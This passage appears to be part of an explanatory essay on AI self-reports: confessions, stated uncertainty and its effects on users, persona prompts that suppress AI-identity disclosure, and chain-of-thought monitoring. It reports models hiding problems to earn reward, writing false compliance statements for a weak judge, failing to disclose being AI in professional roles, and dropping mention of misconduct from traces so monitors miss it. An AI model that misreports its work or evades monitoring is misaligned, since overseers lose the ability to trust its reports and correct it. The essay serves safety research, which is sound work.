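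A system could ask an agent for a report before each irreversible step and block the step if the agent admitted a problem. But if developers trained the agent with this block in place, an admission could stop it from finishing its task and earning the reward. The agent would again have something to gain by hiding problems. OpenAI's confession results come from a set-up that avoids this incentive, so they don't show how honest such reports would be.

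Confessions can indirectly prevent some later misconduct. For example, if they reveal that a grader accepts false word counts, the developer can fix the grader before the next round of training. This fits OpenAI's proposal to use them for monitoring and diagnosis.

### What "I'm not sure, but..." does to users

A warning to a user comes with the answer, so it can still affect what the user does. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 people in the United States, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For two groups, half the answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but...").

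| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | – |
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| AI with general doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |

Doubt expressed in the first person made people agree with the AI less often and raised their accuracy by about nine points. It also lowered their confidence in the AI's answers and their willingness to use the AI, but not their general view of its competence and honesty. Doubt expressed in general terms had smaller effects, which could be due to chance.

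Even when the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people did no better than those who had no AI. One reason may be that the AI's answers replaced their own research. People without the AI reported basing their answer on an internet search about 93% of the time, compared with 19% for those who saw AI answers without doubt. First-person doubt raised this to only 27%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

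Kim and colleagues attached the doubt to answers at random, so it didn't indicate which ones were wrong. It helped mainly because the AI was wrong half the time, which made almost any extra caution worthwhile. In an exploratory analysis of the first-person group, doubt lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. On these rough figures, random doubt helps only if the AI is wrong more than 26% of the time (3.0/(3.0 + 8.4)). If the AI is wrong less often than that, random doubt would make users slightly less accurate.

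Stated doubt should be more useful when it reflects the model's actual confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had people read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers with ordinary explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, their estimates were closer to the truth and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

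Small changes in how a model expresses confidence can greatly affect how often people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". A model that writes "pretty sure" by default could therefore lead users to disregard many correct answers.

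### Newer studies of warnings

More detailed warnings don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions much like those in Kim and colleagues' study. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, another saw a score for each step of the argument, a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red, and a fourth saw none of these.

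Highlighting words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. When people saw scores for each step, they clicked a source link on 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7%, down from 34.2%. They may have relied on the scores instead of checking. None of the three displays significantly changed how often people were right. The quality of the model's uncertainty estimates may partly explain this, since Villavicencio and colleagues didn't select them for quality and such estimates are often overconfident.

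Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 5,151 people, each of whom saw one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with a confidence label, a percentage or sources. These indicators had small effects on trust, and the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

That disappearance is weak evidence against warnings, because a warning is meant to help before the user knows the truth. The comparison also averages over high-confidence and low-confidence versions of each indicator, so by itself it can't show whether low confidence made people cautious. More worryingly, people could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones before the reveal. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, they rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63.

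Interviews with eight users suggest one reason confidence figures help so little. Some took a percentage as the chance the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, so she didn't need to. A perfectly calibrated figure could mislead a reader who interprets it that way.

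Outside experiments, users are at most slightly more likely to check a chatbot's answer when it expresses uncertainty. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. Among replies to claims that a user could check, the odds that the user asked for evidence or confirmation rather than carrying on were 10% higher after an answer that expressed uncertainty. The odds that the user disputed the answer were 4% higher.

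These are associations, and models may hedge more on questions that users would check anyway. The data also exclude any checking that users did outside the chat. Still, they contain no evidence that hedging prompts users to question answers much more often in ordinary use.

### Prompts that suppress disclosure

A model that reliably discloses something in tests may stop when a company gives it a different role. Diep (2025) studied this in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, using one of the simplest facts a model can disclose, that it is an AI. Sixteen open models answered four questions about their expertise, starting with how they acquired their knowledge. A response counted as disclosure if the model identified itself as an AI, described its training or denied having human experience.

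The models disclosed that they were AI in at least 99.8% of responses when they had no assigned role or the role of "AI assistant". When the prompt assigned them the role of a neurosurgeon, financial advisor, classical musician or small business owner, the rate fell to 36.2%. Individual models averaged from 2.8% to 74.2% in these roles, and larger models did not disclose significantly more often than smaller ones.

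Disclosure depended on the role as well as the model. Across all four questions, the models disclosed in 60.1% of responses as financial advisors and 24.0% as neurosurgeons. One model playing a neurosurgeon described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations. It also acknowledged uncertainty and the limits of its knowledge, so a reader checking only for overconfidence could have found the answer reassuring.

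Diep then tried different wordings of the neurosurgeon prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Responses that disclosed being an AI |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| "You are roleplaying as" in place of "You are" | 12.4% |
| "Always prioritize honesty" added | 26.2% |
| "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" added | 66.6% |

The models clearly had the information, and a sentence in the prompt largely determined whether they stated it. A general appeal to honesty did little, perhaps because it doesn't specify whether honesty or the role should take priority. The specific instruction worked much better on average, but its effect ranged from a drop of 8 percentage points in one model to a rise of 89.5 in another.

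The prompts gave the model a human career, and none of the questions asked directly whether it was an AI. The low rates therefore partly reflect models following instructions, and they don't show how often a model would deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asked.

The rates also depend on what counts as disclosure. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) counts ambiguous answers as non-disclosure, whereas Diep accepts indirect acknowledgements. *Disclosure By Design* also includes prompts that forbid the model to say it is an AI. Even so, a developer who tested only the plain assistant would have recorded a disclosure rate of nearly 100% for models that rarely disclosed in a professional role. Other disclosures, including confessions and expressions of doubt, could vary in the same way, so developers need to test them with the prompts they will use.

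### Is readable reasoning worth preserving?

Reasoning traces have two advantages over confessions. The model writes the trace before it acts, so a monitor may be able to step in, and nobody has to know in advance what to ask. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls monitoring these traces a "new and fragile opportunity for AI safety". Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute contributed to the paper.

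Readable reasoning can be worth preserving even if some traces are incomplete or untruthful. A monitor that catches some plans to misbehave is better than none, provided that people don't treat a trace that shows no misconduct as proof of good behaviour. Losing readable traces would also remove one of the few ways to notice unexpected kinds of misconduct.

Some proposals would rely on traces more heavily. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers using them in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Such an argument has to show that the model's reasoning stays readable, which may require deliberate steps in training, and that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down. The second condition is getting harder to meet, since GPT-6 Astra can already solve long mathematics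 problems with no written working.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) gives some reason to think that developers can slow the decline. It identifies three ways monitoring can fail: the trace omits the relevant information, the trace includes it in a form that is hard to understand, or the monitor draws the wrong conclusion from a clear trace. Training for monitorability improved results whether or not a model's traces had become hard to monitor.

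### Better statements and the same conduct

The main danger in training a model's statements is that they may improve while its behavior stays the same. If a developer rewards reasoning traces that show no sign of misconduct, the model can earn the reward either by behaving well or by no longer writing about what it does, which may be easier to learn.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of its runs, and a monitor that never raises a false alarm catches 80% of those runs. The monitor flags 8% of all runs, and about 2% of the runs it clears involve misconduct. Now suppose training changes only the wording of the traces, so that the monitor catches 10% of the misconduct. The model still misbehaves in 10% of its runs, but the monitor flags only 1% of all runs, which looks like a great improvement. About 9% of the cleared runs now involve misconduct.

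OpenAI's word-count experiment is a small example of this. The numbers in brackets were statements about the model's own compliance, and the model learned to write them in training because the weak judge treated them as accurate. Citations carry a similar risk. Biswas and Lin detected appeals to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of the chatbot answers that users could check, but web addresses in only 1.33%. They warn that a transparency score treating the two as equivalent would reward answers for sounding well sourced.

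This objection applies to training that rewards statements for how they look, but not to all training of statements. In the word-count experiment, confessions became more accurate under the same weak judge because the model could earn the reward by admitting a failure. Similarly, rewarding traces that help a monitor predict what the model will do creates less incentive to hide misconduct than rewarding traces that look harmless. *Monitorability Is Trainable* links its gains to more faithful reasoning, which suggests that they are more than cosmetic, but it leaves open how well they persist through further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor.

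A developer can check whether an improvement is cosmetic by measuring what the model does without relying on its statements. In the word-count task, a few lines of code could count the words. If the model's statements improve but the measured word counts don't, training has changed only what the model writes about its work.
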